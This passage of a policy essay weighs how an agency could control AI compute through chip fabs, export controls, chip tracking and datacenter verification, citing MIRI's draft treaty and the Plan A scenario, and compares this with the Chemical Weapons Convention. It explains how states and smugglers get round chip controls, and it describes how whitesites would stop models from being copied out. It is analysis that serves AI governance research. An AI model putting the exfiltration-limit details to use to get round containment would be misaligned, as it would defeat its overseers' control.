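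Whether such a fab could support a secret AI programme depends on how much computing the programme needs. Nvidia's best graphics processor of 2006, a 90-nanometre chip, performed about 0.35 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion, at lower precision, so it does the work of roughly 3,000 of the older chips. Replacing 10,000 H100s would take 30 million old chips, and their small memories and slow connections would add to the difficulty. They would draw more than four gigawatts, which nobody could hide. But if better algorithms cut the compute requirement a thousandfold, the programme would need only 30,000 old chips and about five megawatts. That would take three years at Ho's central estimate of a tenfold reduction each year. At around a hundred chips per wafer, 30,000 chips would require 300 wafers, which is less than a day's output for an ordinary fab.

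The rival could get these chips without building anything secret. *Slowing Moore's Law* notes that counterfeit electronics come from legitimate factories, some of which run extra shifts when they are supposed to be idle. The owner of an old fab could do the same. A leading-edge fab is too large to hide, but 300 extra wafers from a known factory could go unnoticed.

### The export controls as a test

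Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting advanced chips and the means of making them. It owns none of the companies involved, but they depend heavily on American technology, markets or goodwill. Of all the attempts to control chipmaking through chokepoints, this is the closest to what the agency would have to do.

The original rules restricted powerful AI chips, along with the equipment and software for making them, and the US brought in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Officials called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and free trade in the rest. Companies soon found gaps. One limit applied to chips that exchanged data at more than 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia released the H800, which exchanged data at 400 and otherwise closely resembled its best chip. Chinese firms set up shell companies, and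 some built physical bridges between a restricted fab and an unrestricted one next door. The US tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The US loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Officials can now approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the chips must have a performance score below 21,000 on the bureau's scale and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Chips coming from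 other countries still face a presumption of refusal, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), and a parallel order put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips into the US.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the official in charge said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government chose to sell even though nobody had broken its control of the chokepoint. An agency that depended on income from chips would face the same temptation, and its founders would need some way to restrain it.

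Congress may now reverse course and tighten export controls. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Together they target sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China, smuggling, and exports of chipmaking equipment. As of 9 December neither chamber had held its final vote, though Bloomberg expected the bill to pass within days.

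The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year to require that exported AI chips have at least one safeguard against diversion, such as location signals or on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which might give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The chip industry's trade association called tracking potentially infeasible, but Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could be done (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

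Companies that profit from selling chips are not well suited to policing their customers. In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Nvidia's chief executive could not recall how many AI chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, a customer under investigation, or what checks Nvidia had made. An agency that owned the fabs would at least have its own sales records.

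### What China has built since

The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy Chinese equipment. Domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, and chipmakers adding capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. The domestic share has passed 40% in etching and film deposition but is 18% in lithography, where most of the domestic machines are for older chips and packaging.

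SMIC surprised many observers in 2023 by making a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, five years after TSMC began making that generation. SMIC has since moved to a newer process but still uses ASML's machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company, has begun producing immersion DUV machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML is expected to deliver about 260 over the same two years. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the Chinese machines still need testing, but could give fabs an alternative if foreign governments cut off servicing of imported ones.

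Even these machines depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts come from Japan, and that delays in getting them have limited output. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the flagship machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. So China has obtained the lenses, but it still seems unable to make its own at the required quality.

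EUV is much further off. More than 3,000 researchers work on a Chinese programme that Huawei coordinates. The programme completed a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not printed a wafer. One of the programme's leading scientists worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, a sixth of what ASML's production machines deliver. A start-up's prototype produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the programme told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the announcements are partly meant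 to persuade the US that its restrictions are pointless.

Four years of controls have therefore delayed a large state but not stopped it. China could wait while it spent tens of billions of dollars, hired people who had worked for the monopolist and ordered its fabs to buy inferior tools. It could also legally import a great deal of equipment, which the agency would not allow, and it bought a record $49.5 billion worth in 2024. Stricter control from the start would probably have gained more time. But it might also have made the Chinese programme start earlier, and the rise in domestic tools suggests that refusing to sell equipment creates competing suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive argues similarly that China should get older chips so that it stays dependent on American technology, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

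Unlike China, a small group cannot order anyone to buy its machines, and it has no territory where it could spend ten years learning to make mirrors. The chokepoints seem likely to hold for decades against criminals or a private company, unless AI makes the engineering much easier. For a major power that stays outside the arrangement, five to fifteen years is a more reasonable guess, and even that assumes the power starts from roughly where China did.

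### Regulate, own or dismantle

In his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen argued for using fabs as a point of control. He compared the industry to a bow tie, with a huge range of materials and skills going into a few factories whose products go out to every other industry. He argued that economies of scale keep the number of factories small. Anyone who tried to escape regulation by building many small fabs would pay far more for each chip, so progress would slow even if they succeeded.

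Fabs are also fragile. In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory plant dropped for 0.07 seconds, which cut the plant's output for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%. Branwen still did not consider terrorists a serious threat, because fabs are large, isolated and cheap to guard compared with what they cost to build, and the owners would install their own generators after one successful attack on the power grid. A government is more capable because it has missiles, can pass laws and can sustain its efforts for longer. In 2012 the main sites were all in countries allied to the United States.

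Branwen was much less sure that governments would act. When the US alone had nuclear weapons, it considered attacking the Soviet Union or forcing it to accept international control, but did neither, although the danger was clearer than any danger from chips. Branwen was almost certain that nobody would ever bomb a fab to delay AI. He thought China was unlikely to join a voluntary scheme because it put growth first and saw such agreements as a way to hold it back. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed banning faster processors before Branwen did, but later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

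The mildest approach is to regulate chip factories without owning them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal for joint US-Chinese oversight that would require chip factories, their customers and datacenters to register and submit to inspection. It compares this to the rules for makers of controlled medicines such as Xanax, and argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies. That is probably right where governments agree. Regulation would also leave the factories with several owners, so no one body would control the supply. But inspectors would have to judge what legitimate operators were doing with dangerous equipment, a problem that worried the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants in 1946.

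In 2026, Krueger proposed shutting down the most advanced fabs and their suppliers and getting rid of AI chips, under an agreement led by the US and China. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unrecorded chips. They might monitor former industry workers in case any of them started again in secret, but he sees no need to monitor everyone else. He thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in a decade.

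Unlike a singleton-lite, a ban on all EUV machines would leave no monopolist to abuse its position. Violations would also be even easier to recognise than under the 1946 plan, since any working EUV machine would be illegal, whoever ran it. The economic losses would be large. Investors valued Nvidia alone at more than $4 trillion in 2025, and Krueger probably understates what other users would lose, since scientific computing and cloud services also depend on advanced chips.

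Dismantling also leaves nobody with the computers to respond if someone cheats. Suppose a government hides 100,000 AI chips. They add little to its power if an agency has millions, but if everyone else has given theirs up, that government may have the strongest AI in the world. A few years of secret work on algorithms would extend its lead. Under a singleton-lite, the agency could respond, but everyone would have to trust it. Krueger warns that his plan gets weaker every year, as chips spread and small machines become able to run more dangerous models.

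The worry about trust is clearest in a world where everyone knows how to build the best AI and nobody can improve the method much. The only way to get more intelligence would be to get more chips, and chipmakers would decide who got them. Because a chipmaker like TSMC has its customers' blueprints and a manufacturing process they lack, it could keep the chips, run its own datacenters and make everyone else rent computing power.

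ASML has had a monopoly on EUV lithography machines for years, but it has not been able to dictate terms to any government. The Dutch and American authorities tell it which countries it may sell to, and it complies. A company with such a monopoly earns large profits, but it has no army and needs courts, electricity and foreign suppliers. The real power belongs to whoever can give the company orders. A singleton-lite would have both that authority and the fabs, which would give it a kind of power that neither ASML nor TSMC has ever had.

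## Gathering and guarding the world's datacenters and existing chips

Owning every fab would give the agency control of future chips, but chips already sold would keep working for years in other people's datacenters. The agency would have to find those chips, bring them to sites it could guard, and watch for any it had missed. Two recent proposals describe in some detail how the United States and China could do most of this together.

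### How many chips there are and who has them

The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is the number of operations it can perform each second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and perhaps 16 million of them were running.

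The stock tripled during 2025, to 20 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the most recent year's growth at 2.6 times, and a year at that pace would bring the stock to 52 million by the end of 2026. Sales figures give nearly the same number. Tripling means that about 13 million of the 20 million were added in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies about 33 million more in 2026, for a total of 53 million.

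About 50 million is therefore a fair guess for late 2026, but it is extrapolated from rough figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers, does not subtract scrapped chips, and gives most of its estimates an error margin of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

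The chips are also concentrated in one country. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An agency would need American support to reach most of the chips. With that support, it could trace most of the world's AI compute by checking the records of five companies.

Fast growth makes the old chips matter less over time. At 2.6-fold growth a year, half of all AI compute is less than nine months old. If the agency registered every new chip from today but never found any of the old ones, the unregistered chips would still fall to 38% of the stock after one year and 15% after two. Their share falls only while the fabs keep producing. If the agency froze production, the old chips would keep their full share, and it would have to search for them much harder.

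### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would hold AI below that level for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. The main rule is a limit on the number of operations in a training run:

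| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

These limits are low. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required only reports, and only for training above 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they thought setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Low limits also leave some margin as the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls.

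Reaching the limits takes fewer chips than it may seem. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ per chip per day. At that rate, 90 chips would reach the prohibited level in 100 days, and a single chip would reach the monitored level in about three months. The rate is generous because it assumes every chip runs at around two-thirds of its top speed. At a third of that rate, reaching the prohibited level in 100 days would take 270 chips, which would still fit in one room.

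The coalition countries' police and intelligence agencies would look for the chips using compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and inspections on demand. The coalition would then gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. People could keep using today's AI. An Executive Council would govern the arrangement, with the United States and China as its first members.

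Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that governments don't intend to adopt it, and that better training methods could undermine it later.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a year-by-year story of how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a little of the plan, gives the main steps.

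The two governments would first tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move nearly all the chips to licensed datacenters, called "whitesites", which each government would open to the other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten adds that the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time, and would have cruder off switches until the software was ready.

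Unlike under MIRI's treaty, AI development would continue inside these sites. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models and selling access to them, below a capability limit that both governments would raise together. Other countries would join as observers in exchange for datacenters on their territory and a share of the wealth.

Guards at a whitesite would have to stop models from getting out as well as protect against thieves. Plan A would make the network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Sending one terabyte, roughly the size of the largest openly available models, over 20 years means about 13 kilobits a second, slower than a 1990s modem. Even for a file a hundred times larger, the limit would be a little over one megabit a second, far too slow for a datacenter with millions of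 customers. The sites would probably have to specialise, with the most dangerous models kept in almost sealed buildings.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, a figure Astral Codex Ten reports without an error range. The outcome the AI Futures Project fears most is a secret project that stays hidden and advances fast enough to win. It gave a secret project in the scenario less than a 10% chance of doing both, and concluded that starting one would not be worthwhile. A reader who quoted that passage on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. The objection seems right about motives, but it doesn't make the secret project more likely to succeed.

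Concentrated ownership makes the 98.5% target much easier to reach. If the five big American companies declared everything honestly, that would cover 71% at once. Investigators would then have to find about 95% of the remaining 29%. This is the harder part, because it includes chips that passed through resellers and chips that someone has already tried to hide.

### What inspectors could learn

Inspectors would have to check what the known chips were doing and whether others existed. Satellite images and electricity use help mostly with finding unknown chips, because AI datacenters are large and need power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a private group, already maps large sites from satellite images and other public sources,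 and a government could add better satellites and the power to demand electricity records.

Satellite monitoring of datacenters is possible now but imprecise. Epoch's estimate of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, and datacenters below 100 megawatts may never appear in the news or in any database, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. Satellite images also don't show what the computers inside are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using them alongside other methods.

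Sales records are also ready to use, and they are very good for chips that stay with the first buyer but much weaker after a resale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export rules. The 90% range is wide (290,000 to 1.6 million), mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

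Those smuggled chips made up about 3.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 (range 1.5% to 8%). On the central estimate, investigators would have had to find more than half of them, and every other chip in the world, to reach the 98.5% figure. By late 2026 the same chips would be only about 1.3% of the stock, though smugglers have presumably added to them. A Chinese government that had joined the agreement could order the owners to declare these chips, but they are also the ones it could most easily hold back. The 98.5% estimate looks attainable but optimistic, and an agency would do well to plan for several percent of chips to be missing.

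Inspectors could use location checks to monitor chips remotely. A chip with a secret key built into it can answer a message from a server at a known position. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. The method would be least useful for older chips without the feature and for machines that stay offline. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors could not tell whether it was broken or hidden.

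Proof of what a datacenter is running would be the most informative kind of evidence, and it is also the least mature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that does not require the two sides to trust each other's chips:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes along the datacenter's cables.
2. The system commits the operator to a record of the work, for example with a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
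3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random, repeat the computation on separate machines with no outside connection, and compare the results.

Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one record in a hundred is false, inspectors need 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Low limits are safer in principle but harder to enforce, because rarer violations take far more checks to find. A run on 90 chips would be enough to break MIRI's limit in 100 days, but it would be only about 0.013% of the activity in a datacenter with 700,000 chips, and inspectors would need about 23,000 checks for the same chance of finding it.

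In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a datacenter would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. The traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, and operators would probably have to introduce taps there in stages. Astral Codex Ten says the technology that Plan A relies on would take one or two years to prepare. Even if that technology worked perfectly, it would cover only the datacenters where inspectors had installed it.

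### What the missing 1.5% could do

If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and 1.5% of them stay hidden, that is 750,000. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, was using fewer in December 2025 (about 615,000), and Meta's main AI laboratory was using more (about 1 million). So even if the search succeeded as well as the AI Futures Project expects, the hidden chips could equip a leading AI company of a year earlier.

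The largest training run listed by Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the generous rate of 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per chip per day, 750,000 chips perform 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations a day and could repeat that run in six days. At a third of that rate, they would need 18 days. But Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a leading run in late 2026 might be ten times as large.

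| Hidden chips | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | Time for a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025) | 15 to 45 days | 5 to 15 months |
| 750,000 (1.5% of about 50 million) | 6 to 18 days | 2 to 6 months |

A hidden project would take longer than these times suggest. It would also need compute for experiments and people who knew how to train such a model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs. The times are also calculated for chips that all work together in one place. The largest datacenter known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 had the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so 750,000 chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. A single site of that size would be hard to hide. Many small sites would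 be less conspicuous, but the slow connections between them would make a large training run much harder.

Whether a 1.5% gap is tolerable depends on which danger the agency is trying to prevent. Plan A treats it as tolerable because the known chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to one, and by more each year as production continued. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That reasoning works if the danger is that a secret project overtakes everyone else. It is much less reassuring if a model above a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, since 750,000 chips could train very capable models long before the project threatened anyone's lead.

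The same gap would be a bigger problem for MIRI's treaty. The hidden chips could together exceed its limit of 10²⁴ operations within an hour. Split among thousands of separate groups, they would let each group exceed it within 100 days. Not every such run would produce something dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit with a safety margin. But enforcing a limit that low would require finding almost every chip, and finding 98.5% of them would not be nearly enough.

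### Phones, laptops and scattered training

Both proposals concentrate on specialised AI chips and leave ordinary phones and computers alone. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody owns one without knowing it. But ordinary computers can do some of the same arithmetic, and there are billions of them.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (a model near the limit of current ability) on such devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten says the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many devices but could not do it secretly. That seems right, since hundreds of millions of machines would be involved and many of their owners would notice the heat and the dead batteries.

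So many devices are necessary partly because each one is slow and has little memory. The connections between them are an even bigger problem. During training, each chip computes small corrections to the model, which must be repeatedly combined with those from the other chips. A 100-megabit home connection is about 50,000 times slower than 600 gigabytes a second, the original threshold in the US export rules, so linked home computers would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

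Developers have trained models on chips in several places at once, called decentralised training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips. That is 5 × 10²³ operations if the frontier model is Grok 4. MIRI's treaty would allow a run of that size only with approval and monitoring. The small size of these runs is good evidence that nobody today is close to training a leading model on scattered hardware. It is weaker evidence about what people would manage if the agency closed off the datacenters, because developers who can use a datacenter have little reason to try anything else.

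The safety margin could shrink as people buy more devices. Plan A calls for action once the world's consumer hardware doubles, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates but could happen sooner if AI drives a boom. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require consumer chips to be redesigned so that they are useless for training AI. Either step would involve the agency in the phone and laptop market, which a singleton-lite is supposed to leave alone.

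Better algorithms could shrink the margin much faster. At Ho's central estimate of a tenfold improvement a year, the 5–10% needed for today's frontier model would drop below 1% in a little over a year. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to publish a method efficient enough for modest hardware, and thought limits on datacenters would then achieve little. Others replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, and that Plan A includes measures to slow that progress.

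Plan A would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that firms in other countries could keep up. This would spread power more widely, but it would give anyone with hidden chips the best methods for using them. An agency that wanted a lasting monopoly would probably keep its research secret.

### How far licensing falls short of exclusive control

Neither proposal would create an agency with sole control of powerful computers. Under Plan A, companies keep the datacenters and compete with one another. Plan A forecasts about ten AI companies in three to six countries in 2035, each with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. MIRI's treaty would bar everyone, including the governments in charge, from training a powerful model. A singleton-lite, by contrast, would keep powerful computing for itself. Both proposals would also still need inspectors to judge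 what lawful operators were doing. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted exclusive ownership in order to avoid this.

Buying the chips would be expensive but not impossible. The datacenter with 700,000 H100-equivalents cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 50 million would cost about $2.5 trillion. The total might be lower because older chips lose value, but the owners would also want compensation for lost business.

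Keeping control of the chips is a harder problem than paying for them. Under both proposals, the datacenters stand on national territory, within reach of the host government's soldiers. If the agreement broke down while chips were distributed roughly as they are now, the United States would hold around 72% of the world's AI compute and China around 10%. Gathering the chips into fewer places would make them easier to inspect but also easier for a government to seize. An agency with exclusive control would need guards who would refuse orders from the host country, or sites that no single country could take.

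The off switches in Plan A are the closest substitute for possessing the chips. If one agency held the switches for every licensed datacenter, it could shut down any of them without owning or guarding it. But the agency couldn't use the chips itself, and a government that seized a datacenter would have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to look for a way around the switch.

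## Controlling chemical synthesis and general manufacturing

The lowest link in Christiano's chain is control of "all powerful manufacturing and chemical synthesis". It is meant to stop a rival from building a new fab, since guards and off switches protect only existing chips.

That is the only reason his sketch gives. Another follows from the essay he was defending, which was about destructive technology in general. Chemical plants and biology laboratories can produce weapons without a modern fab, so an agency that guarded only computers would not reduce those dangers.

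The agency would need a different list of products for each purpose. To prevent a rival fab, it should list products that are hard to make and come from very few firms, even if they are harmless. To prevent weapons, it should list dangerous products, even if thousands of plants make them for paint, plastics or pesticides. A few industrial chemicals would be on both lists, but most products would be on only one.

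### What a fab buys from other industries

Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the large silicon wafers on which fabs build chips. Wafer makers melt their silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the quartz pure enough for these crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Four Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, used with the newest lithography machines.

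The supply of some tools is just as concentrated. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that apply and develop photoresist. Lithography machines project patterns from plates called masks. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, supply most of the blank plates for the finest patterns, and IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan make most of the machines that write patterns on them. Lasertec, also Japanese, has for years been the only seller of machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light.

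An agency could therefore tighten its control of leading-edge chipmaking by adding perhaps fifteen companies to the list that begins with ASML. A government could afford to buy them. In 2024 a fund backed by the Japanese state bought JSR, one of the four photoresist makers, for about $6 billion.

Concentrated supply does not guarantee much delay, though. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian companies supplied around half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers. Both stopped production within weeks of the invasion. Prices rose many times over, but fabs kept running on stocks and recycled gas while producers elsewhere expanded. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and chip output hardly changed.

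South Korea's experience is closer to what a rival of the agency would face, because another government restricted the supply on purpose. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to stop production. Within a year or two, Korean firms were making much of the high-purity hydrogen fluoride they had imported. They made slower progress with advanced photoresist, which depends on recipes that its makers have refined over decades.

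A country with a good chemical industry can apparently learn to purify a simple substance fairly quickly, so the agency would get more leverage from complicated products such as photoresist. Photoresist also usually spoils within a year, so a rival can't stockpile a ten-year supply before breaking with the agency. An outlaw fab would probably be delayed longer than South Korea was, because it couldn't buy from other countries as South Korea could, though nobody has tested how much longer.

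General manufacturing is much harder to control. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of precise machine tools to the Soviet bloc. But in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines under false export papers, and the allies found out only years later. Many companies in many countries make good machine tools, and engineers can use one machine tool to build a better one, which is how the industry became so precise. An agency would have to own most of the world's workshops to own everything that could lead to a fab.

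### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemistry already has a worldwide system of control, aimed at weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. The convention has 193 members. As of September 2025, only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

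The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much legitimate industry needs them. A fourth group covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals in reportable amounts but might be able to produce something relevant to the convention. Reporting and inspection also depend on quantity. For example, a plant must report a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 sites that members had to declare, of which 5,072 were open to inspection.

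| Group | What it covers | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons chemicals with little or no peaceful use | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals usable for weapons, with some legitimate uses and small commercial output | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals usable for weapons, with large commercial output | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
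| Other plants | Plants that may be capable of relevant production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Owners keep control of their companies, but each member passes laws that require companies to report what they make and to admit inspectors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes Britain's system of declarations, inspections and licences. Inspectors give notice of their visits. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gets at least 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for Schedule 2, and five days for the rest. A company could clean up a laboratory in that time, but probably could not remove a production line without leaving traces.

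The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024. It approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its two-year budget (OPCW, 2025). Even at 241 a year, inspecting all 5,072 sites once would take 21 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an excellent record on declared weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. Members had also destroyed or converted all 97 declared weapons factories.

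Legitimate industry has a good compliance record, but the declarations about it are often incomplete or inconsistent. The OPCW recorded no remaining uncertainties from its 200 inspections in 2024, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Errors on forms also led inspectors to make three trips to plants that did not qualify for inspection. Member states reported 807 international shipments above the declaration threshold for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies.

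Paperwork is often late too. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 72 members met the 31 March 2026 deadline, down from 76 the year before. Belgium missed the 2025 deadline by one day. Most of this looks like ordinary bureaucratic error, but a smuggler's false figures would be hard to pick out among hundreds of innocent mistakes. An agency that owned all the plants would keep only one set of books, which is an advantage of monopoly over policing.

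The convention has done worst against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW confirmed destroyed by January 2016. But the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. Under questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to another weapons factory, four research sites and six more chemical agents. Of the 26 issues inspectors raised from 2014 on, 19 were still unresolved at the end of 2024.

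Inspectors got proper access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that its staff had since visited 20 locations and received 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. At least two of those locations could be sites that Syria should have declared.

For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. In the convention's first 28 years, no member asked for one. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An agency that could order inspections without waiting for a government's accusation might use the power more readily.

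### Could one body own the chemical industry?

Denser inspection would be affordable. The OPCW's 2026 budget includes €33.2 million for verification, or about €9,400, including overheads, for each of the 3,530 inspector-days its staff worked in 2024. At that rate, keeping one inspector at each of the 5,072 sites every day would cost about €17 billion a year, compared with the roughly €5 trillion worth of products that the world's chemical companies sell annually. Inspections are sparse because governments have not wanted to pay for more or let more inspectors in. In November 2025, 32 members were behind on their contributions.

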